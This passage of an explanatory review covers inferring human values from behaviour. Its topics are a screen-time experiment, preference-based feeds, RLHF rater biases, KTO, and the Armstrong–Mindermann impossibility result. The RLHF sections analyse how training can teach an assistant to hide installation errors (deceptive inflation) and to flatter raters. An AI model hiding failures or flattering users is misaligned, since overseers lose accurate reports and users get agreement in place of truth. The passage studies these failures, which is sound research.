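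Participants also predicted their own future use, with a small reward for accuracy, and stated how much money they would give up to keep the limits. Each result helps to identify a different part of the researchers' model:

| Evidence | Result | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Use during the payment | 56 minutes a day lower | How strongly use responds to its price |
| Use after the payment ended | 19 minutes lower, then 12 | How strong habits are and how fast they fade |
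| Use between the announcement and the payment | About 2 minutes lower in the second half of the wait | Whether people allow for habits when they decide |
| Use with limits available | 24 minutes lower in the first three weeks | Temptation |
| Predictions by people with neither treatment | 6 minutes a day too low | Temptation that people don't foresee |
| Money people would give up for limits | $4.20 for three weeks | Temptation that people do foresee |

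In a simplified version of the model, the number of hours a person uses the apps each day is

use = (ξ + ζs − price + γ)/|η|

Here ξ is how much the person likes the apps, s is the habit left over from past use, and ζ is how strongly that habit affects use. The temptation γ is the extra value an hour of use seems to have at the moment of choice, but not beforehand. The last parameter, |η|, is how quickly the value of another hour falls as use increases.

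Without the other evidence, nobody could separate γ from ξ, because only their sum affects use, as with the tempted diner and the donut lover. The experiment separates them in two steps. A price of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so |η| is 2.50/0.93 = 2.68. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours. If they removed all the temptation and nothing else, γ is 2.68 × 0.405, or about $1.09 an hour, and charging people that much would reduce their use to the level they would choose in advance.

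By the same conversion, participants' 6.1-minute prediction error corresponds to $0.27 an hour. They were therefore mostly sophisticated but partly naive, failing to foresee about a quarter of their temptation.

Habit affected how much participants used the apps in the weeks after the payment. Allcott and colleagues estimate that using the apps for an hour less each day in one three-week period leads people to use them for about 20 minutes less each day in the next. Participants predicted this persistence quite accurately. If they had fully acted on it, they would have used the apps for about 16 minutes less each day before the payment began, to make the later reduction easier, but they hardly cut back in advance.

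Habit also makes temptation more harmful in the long run, because giving in today strengthens the urge tomorrow. In the model, removing temptation reduces use by 24 minutes at first and by 48 minutes once habits have adjusted. Those 48 minutes are 31% of the original 153, the share of use that Allcott and colleagues attribute to self-control problems.

The 31% is an extrapolation. Over 12 weeks, the limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and participants spent about half of that time on other phone apps. The model predicted that the effect would grow as habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. People may have lost the motivation to keep their limits, or habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. The participants also weren't typical of American adults, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic. However, most of the paper's alternative assumptions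 give a share larger than 31%.

People may not want limits as much as their choices suggest. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Carrera and others showing that people sometimes accept commitment devices by mistake or to please the experimenter. Those explanations fit a single decision better than they fit this experiment, in which 78% of the people with access to limits still had binding ones in the last three weeks. Yet only 5% of the original sample already used an app to restrict their phone use. The surveys also walked participants through setting limits, and the researchers suspect the effect would have been smaller without this help.

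### Feeds ranked by what people say they want

If time spent is a poor guide, a platform could rank posts by what users say they want to see. In a study by Milli and colleagues, engagement was a weak guide to what Twitter users wanted in general and was misleading for political tweets. The researchers asked 806 users about the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than the political tweets among the latest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations.

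The researchers then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets using that person's own answers. The new selection contained less anger and hostility between political groups. Much of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents, while hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same, so what people want on reflection can also be one-sided. The pool of tweets was also very small, and the engagement algorithm had chosen half of it.

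*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a similar gap among young adults, who said they preferred high-quality news sources but didn't engage with them more. Feeds based on their stated preferences resembled the most engaging feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did. The study was an exercise in arranging news, so it doesn't show whether people would have been happier with these feeds after a month.

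The answers also depend on how someone asks. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared feeds based on an interview with feeds based on participants' own written descriptions. Participants preferred the interview version 48% of the time, their own version 29% of the time, and neither 23% of the time. When a structured form replaced the interview, preferences were split nearly evenly. A platform may therefore learn more about what people want by asking follow-up questions than by just giving them a text box.

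Meta has put a version of this into practice. Its *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking users, while they watch, how well a video matches their interests, and using the answers to help rank videos. Meta reports that its earlier methods of guessing interests had a precision of only 48.3%, meaning that users agreed with fewer than half of the matches those methods identified. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* reports that likes, shares and follows rose after the change. But likes and shares are still measures of engagement, and the survey could miss unwanted scrolling, because someone who has scrolled longer than they wanted to might truthfully answer that every video matched their interests.

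The largest field experiment ranked feeds by researchers' criteria instead of users' wishes. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people, for up to six months, either to their usual feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five altered versions. One version promoted posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. The altered feeds slightly reduced political hostility. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. Participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, and their well-being didn't detectably change. A feed can apparently be better for politics without hurting a platform's business, even if users don't like it more.

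Live tests of feeds that follow users' own instructions are much smaller. The field study in *Compass* (2026) had 15 participants. Both systems it compared filtered out what participants had asked to avoid, so the study couldn't show how such a feed compares with one that ignores users' instructions and maximises engagement.

### Does the person who sets the limit know best?

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective system's preferences as the user's actual ones. Allcott and colleagues make a similar assumption when they call γ temptation. Participants valued an hour on the apps $1.09 more in the moment than beforehand, but the experiment can't show which valuation was right. The earlier one may be wrong because people planning their evening forget how much they enjoy scrolling.

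Relabelling γ as forgotten pleasure reverses the advice but doesn't change the predictions about behaviour. If γ is temptation, and we ignore habits, the extra 24 minutes cost each person about 0.5 × 0.405 × $1.09, or 22 cents a day. If γ is pleasure that the planner overlooked, the limit costs them the same 22 cents. Allcott and colleagues give the first figure but don't do a full welfare analysis, because they can't tell whether past use makes people better or worse off later. They note that after months of using their phones less, people might feel calmer or might miss their friends.

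A simple form of this objection doesn't fit the data. Someone who only underestimated how much they would enjoy an app would expect to put it down early, so they wouldn't pay for a limit. Participants' predictions of their use were only about 4% too low, so they knew roughly how long they would scroll and wanted to prevent it.

But people can predict what they will do without understanding why they will want to do it. The surveys reminded participants of their recent use before asking for predictions, so participants could forecast two and a half hours a day without feeling the apps' appeal. Someone setting a limit on Sunday morning may know they will be on Instagram on Thursday night and still fail to imagine being lonely then. The experiment gives this some support, since participants knew their habits would persist but barely took that into account when deciding how much to use the apps.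 They might neglect their future feelings in the same way when setting a limit.

Experience should correct such a mistake, and most people kept their limits in place for weeks, though they often overrode them. If participants had never exceeded their limits, their use would have fallen from its starting level by an average of 53 minutes a day, but it actually fell by 22. Each override could be a lapse, or a correction by someone who now knew what the evening was like. The delays might help to distinguish the two, because someone who waits 20 minutes and still wants to go back to the app is probably not acting on impulse. Allcott and colleagues leave that comparison to a separate paper.

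Participants with limits reported fewer signs of addiction, such as using their phones for longer than they had intended. But counting that as a sign of addiction already favors the earlier intention. Questions about well-being are more neutral, and the limits had no clear effect on the answers (0.04 standard deviations, p = 0.18). The payment raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, but it had no detectable effect on happiness or life satisfaction. Losing 56 minutes of scrolling a day should have made people noticeably less happy if it gave them a great deal of pleasure that they overlooked when planning, or noticeably happier if it had been doing them serious harm.

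## Human raters who compare the answers of language models

Companies that train language models also learn from people's choices, but they can ask for a judgement instead of counting clicks. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the one they think is better. Raters' choices should be more considered than those of a social media user scrolling on impulse, but flattery, haste and missing information can still affect them. The usual way of learning from these choices treats every mistake as random.

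### From comparisons to a trained model

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, describe it, a language model first learns to predict text and then practises on examples of good answers. Raters compare pairs of its answers, and the company uses their choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The fit usually assumes that

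P(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper from 1952. It is the noisy-rationality model with two options and α = 1. Fitting it means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) builds on the result that if raters choose this way and see everything that matters, unlimited comparisons determine every score up to a constant. Those scores are enough to identify the behaviour the raters want.

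In the last stage, the company trains the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started with. The ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(r/β)

where β sets the size of the penalty. This is the same formula as for a person who deliberates from initial inclinations, with 1/β in place of α.

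### A rater who likes to be agreed with

Suppose a rater with a false belief compares an answer that corrects it with one that agrees with it. The rater values the correction more but, like the tempted diner, chooses the agreeable answer 7 times in 10 because agreement is pleasant. A reward model trained on these choices therefore scores the agreeable answer 0.85 higher.

The last stage of training makes this much worse. If the starting model gave each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the trained model gives the agreeable answer 99.98% of the time. Even if the starting model gave the agreeable answer only 1% of the time, the trained model gives it 98% of the time. Training favors the answers that score highest rather than matching the proportions in the raters' choices, so if a bias makes one kind of answer win most comparisons, the trained model can end up giving that kind almost every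 time.

Hiring more raters doesn't help if they share the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that if the state raters are in when they judge shifts many choices in the same direction, it can distort the reward model even when the raters work independently. The paper proposes an audit for this, but doesn't claim that it has happened to any particular model.

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites growing concern that popular models please their users at the expense of the truth. Raters who enjoy agreement could cause this, but may not be the only cause. Murthy and colleagues used a model of polite speech in which a speaker weighs being informative, being kind, and being seen to balance the two. They fitted it to eight combinations of two starting models, two sets of feedback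 and two training methods. The starting model seemed to affect the final balance more than the feedback or the method. Some of a model's agreeableness may therefore come from the text it learned from before any feedback. The models were small, though, and one set of feedback was synthetic, so the result is weak evidence about human raters.

A rater who prefers the more agreeable of two answers isn't always making a mistake, because they may value kindness as well as accuracy. In the original study of polite speech, people who wanted to be both honest and kind about a terrible cake tended to call it something like "not amazing".

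Length raises a similar problem. Trained models may give long answers because raters mistake length for quality, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the training method can also lengthen answers. They tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When they skipped the practice on good examples, DPO made answers much longer, while their own method kept the length about the same. Both methods used the same ratings, so a preference for long answers among the raters can't fully explain the difference.

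### An error message the rater never sees

Raters can also make mistakes because they see only part of what a model did. Lang and colleagues note that ChatGPT users give its answers a thumbs up or down without seeing the web pages it read. They assume that raters are noisily rational about what they believe happened, which separates this problem from errors caused by flattery or haste.

In one of their examples, an assistant has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 to the rater, and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Success is worth another 10, and failure loses 5. Suppose the attempt works half the time. The assistant can also add a command that hides error messages, but a hidden failure loses 6 instead of 5.

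The rater sees only a log. Suppose that when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, which would make the work worth 1, and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, which would make the work worth −5. The rater would then expect the work to be worth 0.4. A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding the error raises the apparent value of a failed attempt by 4.4.

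| What the assistant does | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Tries to install CUDA normally | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 5.7 |

Standard training selects the last row. The rater would prefer the normal installation only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%. The assistant learns to hide errors even though the rater dislikes hidden errors and reports every preference honestly.

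A second example shows how a rater who dislikes length can end up with a verbose assistant. A successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log. The assistant has installed Python, worth 1, and can try to add a package worth 5, with a loss of 1 if the attempt fails. It can also print a long log to prove that it succeeded, but this lowers the value of a success by 1 because the rater would rather not read it. If the attempt works half the time, trying to install the package is worth 3 on average without the long log and 2.5 with it.

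If the rater is sceptical and thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent log means success, the quiet installation looks worth 0.75, and the assistant learns to print the long log. If the rater is trusting and puts that chance at 90%, doing nothing looks worth 5.5, more than either kind of installation, so the assistant learns not to attempt the installation.

Lang and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In deceptive inflation, the model leads raters to overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the best policy's, which makes it look better. In overjustification, the model does worse work to stop raters underestimating it. They prove that if the log depends only on what happened, and standard training leads to a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these failures compared with the best one.

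People have made such mistakes in practice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The raters sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. The paper also cites work by Wen and others (2024), in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

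### Giving credit for what the rater thought happened

If the designers know what the rater believed, they can include that belief in the inference. In the robot hand example, the approval then shows that the rater values grasping, so the system should reward grasping and not hovering in front of the ball.

Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of the installation examples with a simulated rater. Standard training led to the wrong action in all four. Training that accounted for the rater's limited view led to the right action in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

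Some facts never affect the ratings. When the CUDA installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors. The ratings therefore depend only on the average value the rater places on these two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A reward function can fit every rating even if it gives a huge value to succeeding while ready to hide errors and a low value to succeeding normally. An assistant that learned this function would still hide errors, even though its model of the rater was correct.

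The method also needs a probability for every sequence of events the rater might imagine, which nobody could write down for a real task. Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is correct or easy to read:

apparent value = sum over features of (how strongly the rater believes it is present) × (how much the rater values it)

For example, suppose a rater believes that every program that passes its tests is correct, and gives such programs 10 points. The points could be for correctness, for passing the tests, or partly for each, so we can't infer from these ratings what a program that passes its tests but is wrong would be worth to the rater. If the rater also scored a program that they knew was correct but that had never been tested, we could separate the value they place on correctness from the value they place on passing tests.

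Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The ratings determine the rater's values if the rater's beliefs, across everything they see, vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Designers can work without the rater's exact list of features if they have a richer list that can be translated into it. Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained models could supply such a list, but don't test the idea.

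### Judging something unfinished

Raters often compare unfinished work, such as the first steps of a long task. Even if they see everything that has happened so far, they may disagree about what will happen next. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) ask how to separate what a rater wants from what the rater expects.

In one example, raters compare two clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid, where each step carries a small penalty. The first shows the robot taking a single step left, away from the treasure, and the second shows it taking two steps right, towards the treasure. If raters cared only about the penalties in each clip, they would prefer the single step. Most people would also look at where the robot ends up, and so prefer the two steps towards the treasure.

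In Marklund and Van Roy's model, the score of a clip is

sum of rewards in the clip + V(final position)

where V is how much reward the rater expects after the clip ends. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns scores into choices. Suppose each step costs 1, the treasure is worth 10, and it starts five steps to the robot's right. After two steps right, the robot still has three to go, so that clip scores −2 + 7 = 5. After one step left, it has six to go, so the other clip scores −1 + 4 = 3. But suppose the robot is now at the left edge, and the rater wrongly believes that walking off this edge leads straight to the treasure on the far right. The robot then seems to have one step to go, and this clip scores −1 + 9 = 8.

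The two raters want the same thing but make opposite choices. An earlier model scores each step by how it compares with the best step available. A system that uses this model and assumes the rater knows how the grid works would conclude that the second rater likes seeing the robot step off the left edge. The robot would then keep walking into the wall. Marklund and Van Roy's model uses V to represent the second rater's false belief and does not change the reward.

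They prove that this works in general under two assumptions. First, some reward function describes the rater's preferences about complete futures. Second, the rater judges each clip by imagining how it continues, using one consistent picture of the world in which the robot's starting point doesn't affect how it spends its time in the long run. If a reward function and a V together explain all the rater's choices between clips, that reward function correctly ranks complete futures, even if V is wrong.

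A test of the method used two simulated raters who both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One rater wrongly believed the robot could walk through the outer walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same reward function from both raters' choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when V was larger. When both clips ended in the same place, V cancelled out and learning was faster, so a company could collect fewer ratings if it chose its comparisons carefully.

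This separation works only if some clips show outcomes the rater cares about. Otherwise, the choices would reveal only what the rater expects to lead to those outcomes. The model also assumes that raters see the whole clip, so it wouldn't solve the problem of the hidden error message. And it explains choices that come from mistaken expectations but not ones that come from flattery, so the rater in the earlier example who enjoys agreement would appear to value it.

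### A curve for gains and losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues take a model of human bias from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge risky outcomes. It says that people compare an outcome z with a reference point z₀, and that losses matter more to them than gains:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^0.88 for gains

v(z) = −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88 for losses

The numbers are medians from experiments with money. With these values, gaining $10 feels like 7.6 and losing $10 feels like −17.1.

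A bias-aware observer would run this formula backwards. If someone's reaction to a loss measures −17.1, the observer would infer that they lost 10, and would not treat that loss as more than twice as important as a gain of 10. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) instead trains a language model to maximise the value on a curve like this one, which makes the curve part of the goal, along with any bias it describes.

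In practice, KTO doesn't copy much of it. The method learns from single answers that someone has marked as good or bad, and gives them these values:

good answer: λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))

bad answer: λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to give the answer than the starting model. The reference point z₀ measures how far the trained model has drifted overall from the starting model. A "gain" is therefore a change in the model's behaviour, which no rater experiences. The weights λ_D and λ_U represent loss aversion, but both are 1 by default, so the default version includes none.

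Restoring the extra weight on bad answers made the model worse. When Ethayarajh and colleagues halved λ_D, so that bad answers counted twice as much as good ones, the model's score fell from 52.6 to 30.5 on a set of hard reasoning problems and from 53.5 to 47.0 on school mathematics problems. Doubling λ_D also lowered both scores, though the reasoning score fell less. The researchers suggest that extra weight on bad answers might still help where avoiding harm matters most, as with toxic language.

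The only part of prospect theory that remains is a curve that flattens at both ends. Because of this shape, training largely ignores answers to which the model already assigns a much higher or lower probability than the starting model did. This helps when someone marked an answer wrongly, but it can also mean ignoring a correct judgement that is hard to learn. The shape matters, since replacing the curve with a straight line reduced the score on the reasoning problems to 6.1.

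KTO also beat DPO on the school mathematics problems, by 53.5 to 40.0, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make models more accurate about facts. But these tasks have right answers, so good scores on them don't show that KTO corrects raters' biases or that prospect theory describes how people judge answers.

### Trusting some comparisons less

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct raters' errors directly. They keep the noisy-rationality formula but use a different α for each comparison. Another language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a bias. Then

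α = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the threshold at which the method starts to distrust a choice, and k sets how sharply trust falls around it.

One example is a well-known puzzle about a woman called Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Many people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 75 of 100 raters make this mistake, a reward model with one fixed α will score the wrong answer higher, however low α is.

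With a separate α for each choice, the right answer wins if the α of the mistaken choices is less than a third of the α of the correct ones, because there are three times as many mistaken choices. Suppose k = 10 and θ = 0.5. If the judge gives the mistaken choices a D of 0.8 and the correct ones 0.2, the α values are 0.05 and 0.95, and the right answer wins easily. If the D values are closer together, at 0.55 and 0.45, the α values are 0.38 and 0.62, and the wrong answer still wins.

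The judge has to consider the rater's choice as well as the question. If it discounted every answer to the Linda puzzle equally, it would also discount the correct ones.

Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to bring out biases, one of 205 and the other of 30,000. They report that their method made the trained models more likely to choose the unbiased answer, without harming performance on unrelated tasks. But they simulated the raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four in most tests. Real raters' mistakes may be harder to spot, especially if the judge shares them.

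For some biases, the judge tended to mistake the unbiased answer for the biased one. The researchers corrected this with 20 labelled examples of each bias, reversing the judge's verdicts where necessary. Someone therefore had to know which answers were biased, which is easy for the Linda puzzle but harder when a rater prefers a gentle answer to a blunt one.

Developers have published documents that give raters some guidance on such choices, including Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents describe how a model should behave and contain no estimates of raters' errors. A rule against rewarding flattery might have helped the rater who likes agreement, but it wouldn't help the rater who reads a silent log, who needs to see more of what the assistant did. Lang and colleagues mention two ways to provide that information. Developers could combine cheap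 ratings with a smaller number of expensive ones based on full information, or let raters question the model about what happened. Questioning works only if the model's answers accurately reflect the information it has, and researchers can't yet reliably ensure that.

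## Can values and biases be learned together from behaviour alone?

Horter and colleagues' judge needed someone to tell it which answers were biased. The other methods needed similar help, because a researcher decided in advance what sort of limit each would look for, such as hyperbolic discounting, a short horizon or a false belief. Nobody has a complete list of human biases. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with the computer scientist Rohin Shah, remarks that we can't program in exactly how people fall short of their goals because we don't know that either. The obvious alternative is to give a system a great deal of behaviour and let it infer both what people value and how they go wrong.

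Values and biases can't be learned together from behaviour alone, however much of it we observe. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that any values can explain any behaviour if we assume nothing about how people plan. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. Later methods avoid this problem by starting with extra information about the person.

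### A table of everything someone would do

Christiano had made a similar argument informally in the 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano thought this problem remained wide open.

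The table includes the person's answers to every question anyone could ask them, so a survey would add nothing to it. It also predicts the person's behaviour perfectly. But a machine that follows the table will do what the person would have done, mistakes included. If we want it to do better than the person, for instance at designing a city, it needs information about which entries are mistakes.

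A model can accurately predict what someone does without correctly identifying what they value. For example, a model that treats someone's evening cake as a lapse and one that treats it as a pleasure can both predict that they will eat it. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair."

He accepts that simple models of error work well enough in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another. He is less hopeful about people's decisions in general, which he describes as the product of many interacting processes shaped by evolution. He writes that the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which few people would want an assistant to maximise for them.

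### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, U), where U is a utility function and p is a planner. The pair fits the person's policy π if

p(U) = π

The observer is assumed to know the policy π and the environment perfectly, and so would learn nothing from further watching. Utilities lie between −1 and 1.

In their first theorem, they prove that for any policy and any utility function, some planner produces that policy from that utility function. They also prove that any planner able to produce the policy does so for some utility function.

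To prove this, suppose someone eats cake every evening, and we want to explain the habit by saying that they care only about never eating cake. We can choose a planner that ignores the utility function and always outputs the person's actual behaviour. The same planner would work with any other utility function.

This may look like a trick, since nobody believes that people plan this way. But an observer who rules such a planner out is relying on a belief about people that didn't come from the policy. In Bayesian terms, the probability of the behaviour given a utility function is an average over planners:

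P(π | U) = Σ P(π | U, p) × P(p)

This average is undefined without a prior P(p) over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's claim that statements about what is do not by themselves imply what ought to be.

The advance lunch order helped earlier only because the observer had already narrowed the possibilities to two planners. If the planner can be anything, it can also produce any advance order. The policy in the theorem covers every situation, so the ambiguity remains even if the observer sees behaviour in all of them.

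### How badly a helper could do

A helper who doesn't know which utility function is right might still hope to find a safe course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how little safety is available. The regret of a policy is the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the one followed:

regret(π, U) = V(best policy for U) − V(π)

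The result says that whatever the helper does, some utility function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible.

Suppose the helper must decide whether to serve cake, and each outcome can be worth anything from −1 to 1. Serving cake loses 2 if cake is worth −1 and no cake is worth 1, and not serving it loses 2 if those values are reversed. A helper who tosses a coin loses 1 on average in either case, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Observing the person has not helped, because every utility function is still possible.

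A worst case doesn't show how often a helper would go wrong. Most of the utility functions the theorem allows are absurd, and a helper who gave the absurd ones little weight would usually do much better than a coin toss. But the weights would again have to come from something other than the person's behaviour.

### Five explanations of an evening cake

Armstrong and Mindermann single out three odd explanations, which they call degenerate, and a fourth that reverses the sensible one. In the sensible explanation below, the person would be slightly better off without cake, but temptation adds 0.6 to its appeal in the evening.

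| Explanation | Utility of cake | Utility of no cake | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0.2 | 0.5 | Adds 0.6 to cake, then picks the higher number |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Eats cake whatever the utilities are |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher number |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower number |
| Sign-flipped | −0.2 | −0.5 | Reverses both signs, then chooses as in the sensible explanation |

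All five explanations predict cake every evening. A helper who maximised the utilities would keep cake away under the sensible explanation and provide it under the greedy and sign-flipped ones. Under the indifferent explanation, the helper's actions would not affect utility.

The anti-greedy explanation happens to imply the same advice about cake as the sensible one, but it also implies that everything else the person does is a mistake. Its utility function assigns −1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to every alternative. If the person brushes their teeth and phones their mother on Sundays, a helper who believed this explanation would try to stop both. Under the greedy explanation, everything the person does is exactly what they want, so there are no mistakes to correct.

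The same framework can describe manipulation. Suppose an advertisement makes someone buy a cake they would not otherwise have bought. They may value cake after seeing the advertisement, or their values may have stayed the same and the advertisement made them act against those values. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a helper overrides someone's values when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour has high regret. They point out the uncomfortable consequence that if someone's own choices would get them 6 out of a possible 10, a helper that only maximises their utility gains 4 by taking control.

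### Why preferring simple explanations may not help

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and usually prefer the simplest. Giving simpler explanations a higher prior probability normally overcomes results like the first theorem. The planner that turns a love of pigeons into nightly cake looks contrived, so we might expect a preference for simplicity to rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A program that prints "cake" a million times is short because it needs only the word and a loop, whereas one that prints a million randomly chosen meals has to list nearly all of them. In a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability.

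Suppose the shortest program for the person's whole policy is 1,000,000 bits long, and the code to run a planner on a utility function adds at most 100 bits. Any planner and utility function that together fit the behaviour can be combined with this code to produce the policy, so their combined length must be at least 999,900 bits.

The degenerate pairs are almost as short as that. To build the indifferent pair, we take the program for the policy and attach a utility of zero. To build the greedy pair, we give a utility of 1 to whatever the policy does and add an instruction to pick the action with the highest utility. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with two minus signs added. If each construction adds at most 100 bits to the policy's program, each degenerate pair is at most 1,000,100 bits long, which is within 200 bits of the simplest pair.

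The sign-flipped pair is close in length to the sensible one for a similar reason. A short instruction to reverse the signs of the planner and the utility function turns either pair into the other.

These results depend on the choice of programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair, making that pair the simplest by far, but designing a language to favour the sensible pair requires already knowing what it is. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which the steps above need little code. That seems fair for ordinary programming languages, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem.

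Even with a reasonable language, the proof shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. A sensible pair 200 bits shorter than a degenerate one would still be about 10⁶⁰ times as probable under the prior. Armstrong and Mindermann can conclude that a wrong explanation is the more probable one only if the sensible pair is substantially longer than the degenerate ones, which they conjecture and support with three arguments.

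First, human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair must specify how strong each such bias is in each situation. The degenerate pairs don't need this detail, because they treat the person as always right or always wrong.

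They also argue that judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one sensible pair therefore seems to require information about the judge as well as the person being judged. People have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates someone's values from their mistakes.

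### Could the sensible explanation be the shortest?

A critic can accept the proof and still reject the conjecture. The three arguments suggest that the sensible pair requires a long description, but so does the policy, and the conjecture depends on which explanation is shorter.

A program that prints the Moon's position every night for a thousand years is shorter if it uses the law of gravity than if it lists the positions. The law also implies where the Moon would have been if the Earth were heavier, which isn't in the list, without making the program any longer. In the same way, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain their wishes and their weaknesses. The degenerate pairs would then need to include that program plus some extra code, so a simplicity prior would choose the sensible pair.

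The critic can add that the conjecture's supporters would have to doubt physics as well, because any history of the universe fits an empty beginning and a law that lists everything that happens afterwards. Physicists haven't finished their work either, but few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide to the laws of nature.

This reply does show a gap in the argument. In the reviews NIPS published (2018), a reviewer of an earlier draft made a similar complaint, asking for more rigorous support for the assumption that the sensible pair is complex. The reviewer later found the researchers' explanation convincing. The reviewer also thought that the argument about simplicity was the paper's main contribution and that the regret bound added little to Everitt's work.

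Two explanations of a person's behaviour can make identical predictions, but a helper who acts on the wrong one may do serious harm. This kind of ambiguity is less of a problem in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later blog post about the paper, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, and an engineer could use either one to launch a satellite.

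A comment on that post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. Perhaps drinking coffee is a mistake, and they would rather do without it. Or perhaps avoiding heroin is the mistake, since they would want more if they tried it. With suitable planners, both explanations can predict the same behaviour.

The critic's reply also works only if the shortest program contains a utility function as a separate part. The program might instead describe neurons, or a large collection of habits and urges. Someone would then have to decide which parts of it count as values, and its length wouldn't help them decide.

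The sign-flipped pair remains a problem even if the critic is right about everything else, because which pair is shorter can depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for finding the largest number, the sensible pair might be 20 bits shorter than the sign-flipped one, so the prior would favour it by about a million to one. A language with a built-in command for finding the smallest number is also reasonable, since engineers often write programs that minimise losses. In that language, the sign-flipped pair could be 20 bits shorter, and the prior would favour it by the same margin even though the behaviour is the same.

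Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Finite minds can't run slow programs, so we might penalise running time as well as length. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair still does well, because it takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself. The other two degenerate pairs also do well if the planner can read the program that computes the utilities. Requiring the planner and the utility function to be about equally complex would rule out all three pairs, but it would still allow an explanation that combines the indifferent pair for some situations in the person's life with the greedy pair for the rest.

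### Looking inside Alice's head

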